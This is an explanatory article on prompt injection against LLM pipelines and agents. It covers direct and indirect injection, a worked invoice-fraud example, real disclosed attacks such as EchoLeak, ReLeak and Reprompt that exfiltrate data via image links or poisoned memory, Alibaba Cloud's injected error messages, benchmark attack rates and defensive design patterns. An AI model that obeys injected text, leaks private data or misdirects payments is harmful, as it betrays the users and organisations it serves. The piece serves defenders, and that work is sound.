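# Prompt injection in pipelines and agents: sanitising untrusted data and checking actions

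## Instructions, data, pipelines and agents

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker puts an instruction in text that the software treats as data, and the model follows it instead of doing what its developer or user asked for. A passage submitted for translation might tell the model to stop translating, or an email might tell a mail assistant to forward the rest of the inbox. The attack takes little technical skill because the injected text is ordinary language. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) reports that it has already appeared in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut.

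Prompt injection can do more harm when the software can act as well as write. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden prompt leads an email-monitoring system to download malware. Developers can limit what such a system can do, clean the text before the model reads it, train the model to disregard embedded commands, ask a person to approve consequential actions, or check each action before it runs. How well each defence can work depends on the form in which the model receives its text.

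### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In a chat product, the developer's code stores the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages and the model's replies as separate items, each with a role such as "system" or "user". Before the model runs, software combines these items into one sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a library of open models, describes how a template writes the messages one after another into a single string, with short markers to show where each role begins. The string is then converted into tokens.

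The markers are a convention that each model learns in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and either model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the code leaves out the marker that opens the model's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

A system built on a language model puts web pages, files and emails in the same context as text from the developer and the user. Separators divide the parts of this context but do not isolate their privileges. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, contrasts this with ordinary programs, which have isolated interfaces for different kinds of input. Apart from what the developer and the user supply, the context is largely untrusted data, meaning any content that someone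 else could have written or altered.

The markers do leave a weak trace inside the model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured it with "role probes". They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output (text returned by outside software). Then they trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which role's markers surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, only the markers could account for differences in the activations.

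Next they ran the probes on user messages from 200 real conversations, first with the proper markers and then inside the markers for tool output. Even inside the tool markers, the probes gave "user" an average probability of 76–88%, depending on the model, and never gave "tool" more than 20%, so the style of the text affected how the models represented it more than the markers did.

Injected commands also succeeded more often when the probe scored them higher as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% for the lowest-scoring commands and 70% for the highest-scoring ones. Ye and colleagues probed four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may represent roles differently. A model with a weak boundary can still resist injected commands. In a separate test by the same researchers, a plain injected command worked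 at most 2% of the time on every model except OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. They attribute this resistance to training on familiar attacks, which would leave a model exposed to unfamiliar ones.

The sequence also holds the model's own earlier replies. Ye and colleagues point out on the paper's project page that if someone rewrites one of these replies, the model has no other record of what it wrote. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) had earlier proposed a formal definition of the missing property, instruction-data separation, for models that answer a single prompt, and a way to estimate it without access to a model's internal states.

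### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted a prompt that asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore those directions and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection and argued that it was a security hole, because developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to users' input.

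Goodside's examples are direct injection, because the person typing to the system supplies the hostile text. In indirect injection, a third party plants the text in something the system will read, and the user may know nothing about it. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that the attacker was the user. They showed that someone with no access to a system could leave instructions where it was likely to retrieve them, such as on a web page or in a code repository, or could email them to a mail assistant. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. They compared a model that processes untrusted text to a computer that runs a stranger's program.

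Some cases fall between the two. Greshake and colleagues describe a website that inserts a prompt into the text its visitors copy. A visitor who pastes that text into a chatbot unknowingly submits an attack that someone else wrote.

Definitions of prompt injection differ. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for cases in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both direct and indirect attacks without distinguishing them. The distinction is still useful because it affects who is harmed. A direct attacker is usually trying to get round the developer's rules, whereas an indirect attacker can use the system to harm its own user, who may have asked only for a summary.

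### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a weakness that web developers have known about for decades. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a database command, written in the language SQL:

`select * from customers where name = '[what the visitor typed]'`

If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the command, which might delete the table. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder and passes the name separately, so the database treats the name only as a value, whatever characters it contains.

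Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one input for instructions and another for named blocks of data. A reader pointed out that an OpenAI model already accepted "instruction" and "input" as separate fields, and that injections in the "input" field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that such parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

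David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He worries that security staff who know SQL injection well tend to assume that prompt injection is the same sort of problem and can be fixed in the same way. Like other attacks in its family, SQL injection passes data off as instructions. But a database engine processes commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because underneath there is "only ever 'next token'". Detectors, special training and labels that mark text as data all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

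The post instead calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its privileges on behalf of a less privileged party that has tricked it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write files in its home directory. A user gave the name of the billing file in that directory as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

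Hardy's compiler held authority from both the operator and the user, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy's solution was to give it a separate "capability" for each file, a reference that both identifies the file and authorises the compiler to write to it, so that the user's authority could never open the billing file. David C argues that nobody can fix a language model this way. The reason may be that the model receives a sequence of tokens in which sentences carry only labels, not the authority of whoever wrote them, and the model can misread those labels.

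David C slightly overstates the case in saying that models make no distinction between one kind of text and another, since the role probes show that models do register the markers. The argument still holds, because an attacker can imitate the distinction by writing in the right style, so it gives no guarantee. But the argument concerns only the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe that careful design may keep a whole system secure even when the model is vulnerable, and the NCSC post also relies mainly on fixed limits outside the model.

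Lecture slides from UT Austin still list SQL injection and prompt injection together as an old class of bug on a new surface. The comparison is fair as a statement about the cause, but David C objects to what people infer from it about the fix.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) instead likens the attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people, and says that the most effective real ones increasingly look like it. It compares the model to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and whom some customers will lie to. On this view, resistance depends partly on judgement, and OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human worker does. If David C is right, better judgement may make attacks less likely to succeed, but it will not supply the missing boundary between instructions and data. The Decoder's *OpenAI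 admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading and reports OpenAI's admission that deterministic guarantees are "challenging". OpenAI and the NCSC both advise building systems on the assumption that some attacks will get through, so the disagreement matters less to developers than it might seem.

### Pipelines and agents

How much damage a confusable model can do depends on the software around it, and people use the terms for that software loosely. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complained that people who say "agent" tend to assume everyone shares their definition. The complaint introduced a December 2024 post with the same title, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, that Willison considered an exception. Their post separates workflows, in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, from agents,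 in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

"Pipeline" is another word for a workflow in this sense. Ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and calls a model at some of them. For example, a model might write an outline, code might check the outline against certain criteria, and a model might then be called again to write the document. Another common pipeline uses a model to sort customer queries into refunds, technical problems and general questions, and code sends each type down its own branch. The model's answer selects the branch, but a programmer decided in advance which branches exist and what happens in them.

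An agent runs in a loop, and Wang and colleagues describe the usual cycle. The model starts with the system prompt, the user's request and sometimes documents from a database, and may reason about what to do. It then produces a tool call, a structured request that names an action, such as sending an email, and gives the details. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before producing its next call. The cycle continues until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit set in code, such as a maximum number of rounds. Schluntz and Zhang recommend agents for open-ended work where nobody can predict the number of steps, but warn of higher costs and compounding errors.

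Many products mix pipelines and agents. Schluntz and Zhang present their designs as patterns for developers to "shape and combine", and a mostly fixed pipeline might hand its difficult cases to an agent. One of their designs is hard to classify even on its own. A central model decides how to divide a task, hands the parts to other model calls and assembles the results, yet they class the design as a workflow. For security, knowing whether code or a model decides each next step is therefore more useful than a label for the whole product.

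### Sources and sinks

Security engineers use two older terms, source and sink, to trace an attack from its entry point to the damage. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* explains them for conventional software, again using SQL injection. A source is a place where outside input enters a program, such as a field in a web request. A sink is a function that becomes dangerous if such input reaches it unchecked, such as one that runs a database command. A program is vulnerable when it has both and data can travel from the source to the sink without being validated or made safe.

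OpenAI applies the same analysis to agents, with broader definitions. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that turns this influence into harm, such as sending information to a third party or following a link.

Taint tracking is less precise for language models than for conventional code. GitHub describes it as marking outside input as unsafe and keeping the mark when the program joins that input to other text. A tool can often follow a value through conventional code line by line. In a language model the mark spreads very widely, because any token in the context can affect any token the model writes afterwards. Once a model has read one untrusted email, a cautious engineer has to treat its whole output as something the sender may have influenced.

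### The invoice example

Consider a company whose suppliers send their invoices by email. The company could automate the work in either way.

In the pipeline, code fetches each email and passes its text to a model with a fixed instruction to extract the payee, the account and the amount. The model returns those three values, and code uses them to prepare the payment. The model has no tools, so it cannot open a file or write to the supplier. Every email goes through the same steps in the same order. If an invoice looks odd, for example because its total does not match the purchase order, the pipeline has no step for finding out why.

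The agent receives a looser instruction, to handle today's supplier mail. It has tools to read mail, search the company's files, send email and create payments. The model might list the new messages, open an invoice, search the files for the matching order and find that the totals differ. It might then email the supplier about the difference, open the next invoice, find that it matches its order and create the payment. On another day the same instruction could produce a quite different series of actions. Each message and file the model opens stays in the context while it decides what to do next.

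Such a system is plausible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that searches files for the month's invoices and emails the information to an accounting department. The system's instruction is also close to one OpenAI advises users against, "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because such broad instructions make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model.

In both systems, incoming mail is a source and the payment step is a sink. The agent can also send email, which is another sink, and it can search files that the pipeline's model never receives. Some of those files probably began as attachments from suppliers, which makes the file search a source too.

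## How injected text travels through each design

Suppose an attacker sends the company an invoice with a real supplier's name, an amount the company really owes, and the supplier's usual account number in the usual place. Elsewhere in the invoice, the attacker includes a passage meant for any software that reads it, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and asking for payment to a different account, which belongs to the attacker.

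### The invoice in the pipeline

When the code passes this email to the model, the model has two account numbers to choose from. If it ignores the passage, it returns the genuine number and the attack fails. If it follows the passage, it returns the right payee, the right amount and the attacker's account, and the code prepares the payment as it would for any other invoice.

The attacker has not changed which steps ran. Security researchers call the choice and order of actions the control flow, and the values passed to those actions the data flow. The pipeline's control flow is protected because a programmer wrote it and the model cannot add to it, but this does not protect the data flow. A log of the run would show the usual steps in the usual order, so an auditor would have to compare the account number with an older record to notice anything wrong.

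Injected text is similarly limited in pipelines where the model picks a branch. Text in a customer's query could send a technical complaint down the refunds branch, but it could not create a new branch. Injected text can still pass from one step to the next, although the invoice model's three short values leave much less room for it than free text would. If that model also returned a free-text comment, and a second model summarised the week's comments for a manager, the first model might copy the attacker's words into the comment, where the second would read them.

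This pipeline is also vulnerable to ordinary invoice fraud, in which the attacker prints the wrong account number in the usual place and includes no instruction. The model would extract the number correctly and the company would pay into that account. A model that resisted every injection would not prevent this, because the pipeline takes payment details from an email without checking them against anything. Injection also lets an attacker send an invoice that can look right to a person who glances at it and still produce the wrong payment.

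### The invoice in the agent

When the agent opens the same message while working through the day's mail, the injected text enters the model's context and stays there as the model handles other suppliers' invoices, so it can affect those payments too. The pipeline makes a fresh model call for each invoice, so injected text in one invoice can affect only that invoice's payment.

The simplest result is again a payment to the attacker. In a nearly identical scenario from *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences, a user asks an agent to pay a bill saved as a file, and the bill contains an instruction to send the money to another account. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 576 attacks on agents in a simulated bank, combining 16 user tasks with nine attacker goals and four styles of injection. Across nine open models, the attacks hijacked between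 82% and 100% of runs. In most of these runs the agent carried out the injected command at its first opportunity, which would give a person watching little time to step in. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models.

The attacker can also use the passage to request actions that the pipeline cannot perform, such as searching the company's files for other suppliers' bank details. The search results enter the agent's context, and a further line might contain an instruction to email them to an address the attacker controls. Neither action is unusual for this agent, which normally searches files and writes to suppliers.

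It might also ask the agent to read something else, such as a web page with further instructions. The attacker can then keep the invoice short and bland and decide later what to request. Researchers at the security company Varonis used this kind of staging in Reprompt, an attack they demonstrated on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the first prompt only started an exchange with the attacker's server, which then sent the real requests and could base each one on the previous answer. Inspecting the first prompt would not have revealed what data the attacker wanted. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, which did not affect the enterprise version of Copilot.

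Finally, the passage could include an instruction to save a note in the supplier's file confirming the new account. An agent that searched the files a month later would find the note among the company's own records, with nothing to show that it came from an attacker's email. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, points out that an attacker who plants text once in a shared document or web page can affect many later runs, and several different agents, without doing anything more.

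The agent has one advantage over the pipeline. Because it runs in a loop, it can search for the matching order, find the old account number there and email the supplier to ask about the change. A model that did this reliably would catch both the injection and the ordinary fraud.

### Entry points

Email is only one way in. The table compares the main entry points in the two designs.

| Entry point | Pipeline | Agent |
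|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | Only where a programmer added a search step, often once per run | Whenever the model decides to search |
| Web pages | Only pages that the code fetches | Any page the model opens, including pages that other pages link to |
| Tool results | Only results that the code passes to a model | The result of nearly every call |
| Error messages | Code usually handles them, and the model never sees them | They usually enter the context, because the model has to decide what to do next |
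| Stored memory | Absent unless a programmer feeds earlier output back in | Common in assistants that keep notes between sessions |
| Uploaded or pasted text | Often the main input | Present wherever a user can type or attach files |

Nearly everything in the pipeline column depends on a decision a programmer made in advance, so a reviewer can list a pipeline's entry points by reading its code. For an agent, the reviewer can list the tools but not which pages and files the model will open with them.

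Many products search a store of documents and add the best matches to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that retrieve documents, notes that a fixed design of this kind exposes the model to hostile text in only one search, whereas an agent may encounter it in each further search. The attacker can also influence what the agent searches for. In *KidnapRAG* (2026), an attacker who could only publish documents planted three of them. The first was written to appear in the agent's first search, the second led the agent to reword its query, and the third supplied false evidence for the new query to retrieve. This attack outperformed earlier poisoning attacks on several agent frameworks. The second document would not have this effect in a pipeline with one fixed search, because the pipeline would not issue a new query.

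Models also obey injected text more readily through some entry points than others. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested several models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. On average, attacks succeeded 38.4% of the time through web pages, 60.5% through email and 69.4% through skill files, which are instructions that users install to teach an agent a task. Skill files are hard to handle for any defence that separates instructions from data, because users install them for the agent to follow. China's national computer emergency response team has warned that attackers can upload malicious skill files to public collections (The Hacker News, *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration*, 2026).

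Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it arrived. Varonis found a chain of flaws in Copilot, which it named CoSnitch. One of them let a web page write the attacker's instructions into the user's permanent memory store when Copilot summarised the page. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the planted instructions survived a password change and re-enrolment of the user's device. Microsoft has patched the flaws.

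Injected text can reach the model as if the user had typed it. In both Reprompt and CoSnitch, a link to Microsoft's own site carried a prompt inside the address, and clicking the link submitted that prompt. Varonis demonstrated another one-click attack, SearchLeak, on the enterprise version of Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes how SearchLeak combined an injected prompt with two conventional web flaws to extract emails, calendar entries and files. Text that arrives this way carries the user's role marker, so a defence that teaches the model to treat documents and tool results as untrusted would not cover it.

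### EchoLeak and ReLeak

In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. They called it the first "zero-click" attack on a major AI application, meaning the victim did not have to click a link or open the hostile message. To answer an employee's question, Copilot searched their mailbox, files and chats and added the results to the model's context.

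*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers injected text through an email, which anyone outside the organisation could send. They made the email long and covered many workplace topics, so that some part of it would match an ordinary question and reach the model. They addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and Microsoft's detector let it through. The instructions were to put the most sensitive information in the context into the web address of an image.

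The sink was the display of the answer. To show an image in an answer, a browser requests it from the address given, and whoever runs the server at that address can read the whole address. Microsoft had restricted the sites from which Copilot's page could load images, but the permitted sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would pass the request on to an outside server. Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed to the researchers that the flaw had affected no customers.

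Copilot needed no tool for sending data in this attack. It ran a search and wrote an answer, much as a simple pipeline would, and the browser then sent the data by fetching an image. Developers who withhold tools from a model therefore still have to consider what other software will do with its output. In the invoice pipeline, an account number stored in a database cannot cause an image to be fetched, but a free-text note about the supplier might if staff view it on a web page.

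Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation". An email from outside the organisation should have no control over the organisation's internal data, but instructions in the email led the model to combine the two. This is a version of Hardy's confused deputy.

The same team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on December 3, 2026, under the name ReLeak. They had used AI agents to write and test the hostile prompts, which again reached Copilot in an email that it read during a normal request. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes their finding that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one "presented as a routine business requirement". This is consistent with the role-probe finding by Ye and colleagues that the style of a text can matter more than the markers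 around it. In the invoice example, a hostile invoice could keep close to the usual style, because genuine invoices are full of business requirements such as payment terms, reference numbers and changes of bank details.

The three attacks differed in how the data left, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* sets out:

- Copilot put the information into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the image. Microsoft patched this on November 15.
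- Copilot created a document containing a link with the information in it, and a Microsoft background service that processes new files followed the link. Microsoft patched this on November 11.
- Copilot ran code in its sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet, and the code sent the information straight to an outside server. Microsoft patched this on September 17.

The first two attacks resemble EchoLeak, but a different service made the request. In the second, the request could go out even after the chat had ended, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Someone watching only the conversation could have missed it. The third relied on Copilot's ability to execute code, which is closer to what an agent can do. Each patch addressed a particular flaw, but the researchers consider the general problem unresolved because Copilot can still treat an attacker's content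 as instructions and obey them. They also complained that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak.

All of these were demonstrations, and Cato knew of no customers whom ReLeak had affected. That is mildly reassuring at best, since victims can find such attacks hard to notice. The EchoLeak email, for instance, could also include an instruction to Copilot not to cite it as a source. News reports sometimes blur the difference between demonstrations and actual attacks. The Hacker News called the risks of prompt injection in OpenClaw "not hypothetical", but its evidence was another demonstration, in which the security company PromptArmor showed that link previews in messaging apps could leak data as soon as the agent replied.

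### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

On December 1, 2026, a developer reported on the Chinese forum V2EX that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, which developers and their AI agents use to manage cloud services, had begun to return strange errors after about an hour of ordinary queries. Some of the errors contained a block of more than 7,000 bytes of English text written for an AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the information the agent was told to send back, none of it related to the queries: the computer's login name, its public IP address, the developer's email address from the version-control software, the address of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and available tools.

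The developer then tried to trace the source of the text. A separate program confirmed that the connection carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and nothing on the machine seemed to be altering the traffic. A different program also received the text, provided that it identified itself exactly as the official tool did. According to *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, normal responses returned when the developer changed the version number in that identifier. One other forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

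Alibaba Cloud acknowledged the responses on December 2. It called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by an AI agent's high rate of requests, and said it would use the details only for security. It promised to trigger countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and to stop returning them as prompts. The explanation does not quite fit the developer's tests, in which a single request brought the text back, though the earlier hour of heavy use may still have affected how the account was treated. The developer never sent the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

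In this case, the source was a cloud provider's genuine server. The route was an error message that the tool returned and the agent would read to decide what to do next. The potential sink was the agent's ability to look up local details and send them to the address given. The only fix so far is a change in the company's policy.

The case is a problem for the common advice to connect agents only to trusted services. The certificate showed that the text really came from Alibaba Cloud, but not that the developer's agent ought to obey it. The provider's responses were untrusted data by the definition used here, since neither the developer nor an authorised user wrote them, although few engineers would have thought of their own cloud provider that way. A conventional script would probably have failed on the unexpected reply and logged it, and the text could do nothing in the log unless someone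 later gave the log to a model.

### Does the loop itself make a model easier to fool?

An agent reads more untrusted text than a pipeline and can do more damage if it follows an injected command. It is less clear whether running in a loop also makes a model more likely to follow one. A clean test would give the same model the same injected command in a single call and in an agent, with everything else unchanged. The closest experiments each change something else or test a different kind of attack, and their results are inconsistent.

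*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) comes closest to comparing a pipeline with an agent. Both systems used GPT-5-mini to answer 921 factual questions from a large store of Wikipedia passages. The pipeline searched once and passed the ten best matches to the model in a single call. The agent could search any number of times, reword its queries and open individual documents. Without an attack, the two were almost equally accurate, at 92.0% and 92.4%.

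Korn then planted one false passage for each question, in either a plain or a crafted version. The plain passage stated a wrong answer in an encyclopaedic style. The crafted one also claimed that sources giving the correct answer were out of date, and repeated the question so that the search would find it. The comparison covers questions that each system had answered correctly before the attack and for which the search found the planted passage. On these, the crafted passage fooled the pipeline 81.9% of the time and the agent 43.8%. The plain passage fooled the pipeline 49.3% of the time and the agent 14.9%.

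The likely reason is that the agent could look for other sources that agreed or disagreed. If so, the result would carry over to the invoice agent only where the company holds an independent record of the supplier's account. Korn's systems always had a correct passage to compare against, because the test used only questions for which the first search also found one. Unlike the attacker in *KidnapRAG*, the attacker in Korn's test did not tailor the passages to agents. The planted text was also a false statement, and a model that is good at weighing conflicting statements may still obey a command, which does not conflict with anything.

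Another comparison suggests the opposite. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave malicious requests to a chatbot and to a web-browsing agent built on the same kind of model. The chatbot refused every request, while the agent followed 46.6% of them. By adding and removing parts of the agent, they traced the difference to three features: the agent software placed the user's goal in the system prompt, generated actions one step at a time, and fed the history of actions and web pages back to the model. They suggest that a model asked only for the next click may never consider what the whole series of clicks is for. But the malicious requests came from the user, so the agent's failure was not indirect injection, in which an agent obeys a third party's instructions. The models are also nearly two years old.

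In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with 38 harmful requests that it refused when asked plainly. After an attacking model had reworded each request up to four times, 15 of them succeeded against the model alone. The researchers then inserted the 15 successful prompts at 29 points in the work of an agent system that analysed a shop's sales. The prompts succeeded 57% of the time on average when they appeared as a user message, and 40% when they appeared as a tool result. But some requests that had failed against the model alone succeeded once the attacking model reworked them inside the agent.

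Both halves of this result are less informative than they look. The researchers chose the 15 prompts because they had all worked on the model alone, so in any new setting their success rate could only stay the same or fall. The attacks inside the agent had five rounds of rewording instead of four, and many more places to try, so some extra successes were likely whatever effect the loop had. The gap between 57% and 40% is better evidence, since the prompts and the model were the same. In this test the model obeyed text labelled as a tool result somewhat less often than text labelled as the user's, but it still often did so.

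*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) seems to contradict this. When users directly asked for something harmful, every combination of model and agent software refused every time, yet several often carried out harmful goals that arrived in emails, documents or tool results. But the testers had not optimised the direct requests, so the difference may be due as much to the effort put into the attacks as to the channel. A model's refusal rate in chat is still a poor guide to how it will respond to harmful instructions in the material it reads.

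Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested whether a loop makes models less reliable even when nobody is attacking. Four open models had to follow conduct rules in a simulated bank. In the pipeline version, code looked up everything relevant and the model returned one list of actions. In the agent version, the model called one tool at a time for up to twenty steps. Over 156 cases per model, the models handled 90.5% correctly in the pipeline and 88.8% in the loop. The gap was about four points for one model and zero for another. So a loop need not make a model much less reliable, and any large difference under attack probably comes from the attack itself.

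Whether an injection attack succeeds can depend on the agent framework as well as the model, so a single figure for all agents would hide differences between them. In *ClawSafety*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, another agent framework. Email was more dangerous than skill files in Nanobot but less dangerous in OpenClaw.

When the injected text arrives may matter too. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tests this by planting an injection in the result of the first, second or a later tool call across 20 scenarios. An attack counts as a success only if the attacker's target appears in the details of a tool call that takes an action. A low success rate for late injections would not by itself show that agents grow more resistant as they work, because an agent near the end of its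 task has few calls left to make. An agent that works through mail all day does not have this limit.

Longer tasks might be more dangerous than short ones. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that run length was associated with attack success, but treats this as a reason for controlled experiments, not as evidence of a cause. Successful attacks may instead make runs longer, because a hijacked agent is doing the attacker's work as well as the user's. *INFUSE* also found that more capable models were not reliably more resistant and that agents seldom refused an injected command openly.

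Even if an agent is harder to fool with any one document, as it was in Korn's test, it may lose that advantage by reading more of them. If each hostile item succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* items succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a hostile item has a 2% chance of fooling the pipeline and a 1% chance of fooling the agent, an agent that reads two such items is about as likely to be fooled as a pipeline that reads one. For an agent that reads ten, the risk is nearly 10%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one wording will often resist it again, so the formula overstates the risk when an attacker plants the same sentence everywhere. It is more accurate when the attacker varies the wording.

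## Limit the system before it reads untrusted text

An attacker can offset a defence that halves the chance of a hostile email working by sending twice as many. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because the attacker's job is to find the other 1%. The alternative to relying on such defences is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and to build the system so that little harm follows.

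Beurer-Kellner and colleagues turned this assumption into a principle. Once a model has read untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger an action with negative side effects on the system or its environment. The principle also covers the model's output, which must not leak private data through a link, as Copilot's answer did in EchoLeak, or mislead another agent later.

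Unlike a model's training, a limit of this kind can be checked by reading the code, holds against wordings nobody has thought of yet, and still holds if the vendor replaces the model. But it also makes the agent less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with the current kind of language model, so they look for narrower agents that are still useful.

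David C passes on a simpler version of the principle, from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A company would let a supplier submit an invoice and ask about its own orders, but not search the company's files or create payments. The invoice agent should therefore lose those last two powers as soon as it opens the supplier's email. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the risk remaining after such measures may not be a good use for a language model.

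This rule is stricter than the older principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its job requires. Agents need least privilege too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it may take there. But least privilege is not enough, because indirect injection exploits access that the user legitimately has. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a booking assistant that has only its user's calendar permissions. This limit stops the user from reading a colleague's calendar through the assistant, but a malicious instruction in an event description can still misdirect it. One simple remedy is to show the assistant which times are free and withhold the descriptions.

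### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that put the principle into practice, and apply them to ten case studies.

An action selector uses the model to translate the user's request into a choice from a list of actions that a programmer wrote. A shop's chatbot might choose between fetching a link to the customer's last order and pointing the customer to the password settings. The model never sees what the actions return, so text planted in a tool result cannot mislead it. This design also removes most of the model's usefulness. An assistant for organising files could run ready-made commands, but it could not judge which files look like tax documents, and it would refuse any harmless request that the programmer had not foreseen. A hostile prompt that the user types or pastes can still make the model select the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be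 safe to run.

In plan then execute, the model may see results only after it has committed to a list of actions. If the user says "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the plan is to read the calendar and then email a fixed address. A calendar entry written by an attacker can change the body of that email but cannot add a recipient or a third step. The pattern suits predictable work and fails when the choice of one command depends on the result of another. Even a short plan can allow harm, since a file assistant that has committed only to finding and moving files could move sensitive ones to a public network drive.

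In the map-reduce pattern, the system gives each document to a separate model call that has no tools, restricts what the call may return, and combines the answers in a later step. To collect the month's invoices, for example, the system can have each call answer only whether its file is an invoice, then email the matching files to the accounting department. An attacker can get a hostile file included, but could have done the same by sending a real invoice, and the file cannot affect how the system treats other files. Likewise, instructions in an applicant's CV could inflate that CV's score but could not make the system ignore rival candidates. The step that writes the email must not read the files it attaches, because hostile text in them could then influence that step. The pattern loses any information that the answer format leaves out. A tool that summarises product reviews this way can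 report only on headings chosen beforehand, such as "good price" or "easy to use".

Willison had already proposed a more general arrangement in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request, plans and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text and stores each answer under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model can pass this name to a tool without seeing the contents, and ordinary code substitutes the real value when the tool runs.

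The privileged model therefore has to work without seeing the untrusted text. To compare job applicants, it would write a sentence with gaps for the name and years of experience, which code would fill in. An attacker may still control what goes into those gaps. If a quarantined model has been reading the user's other mail, a hostile email could get it to hide private data in the reply it drafts.

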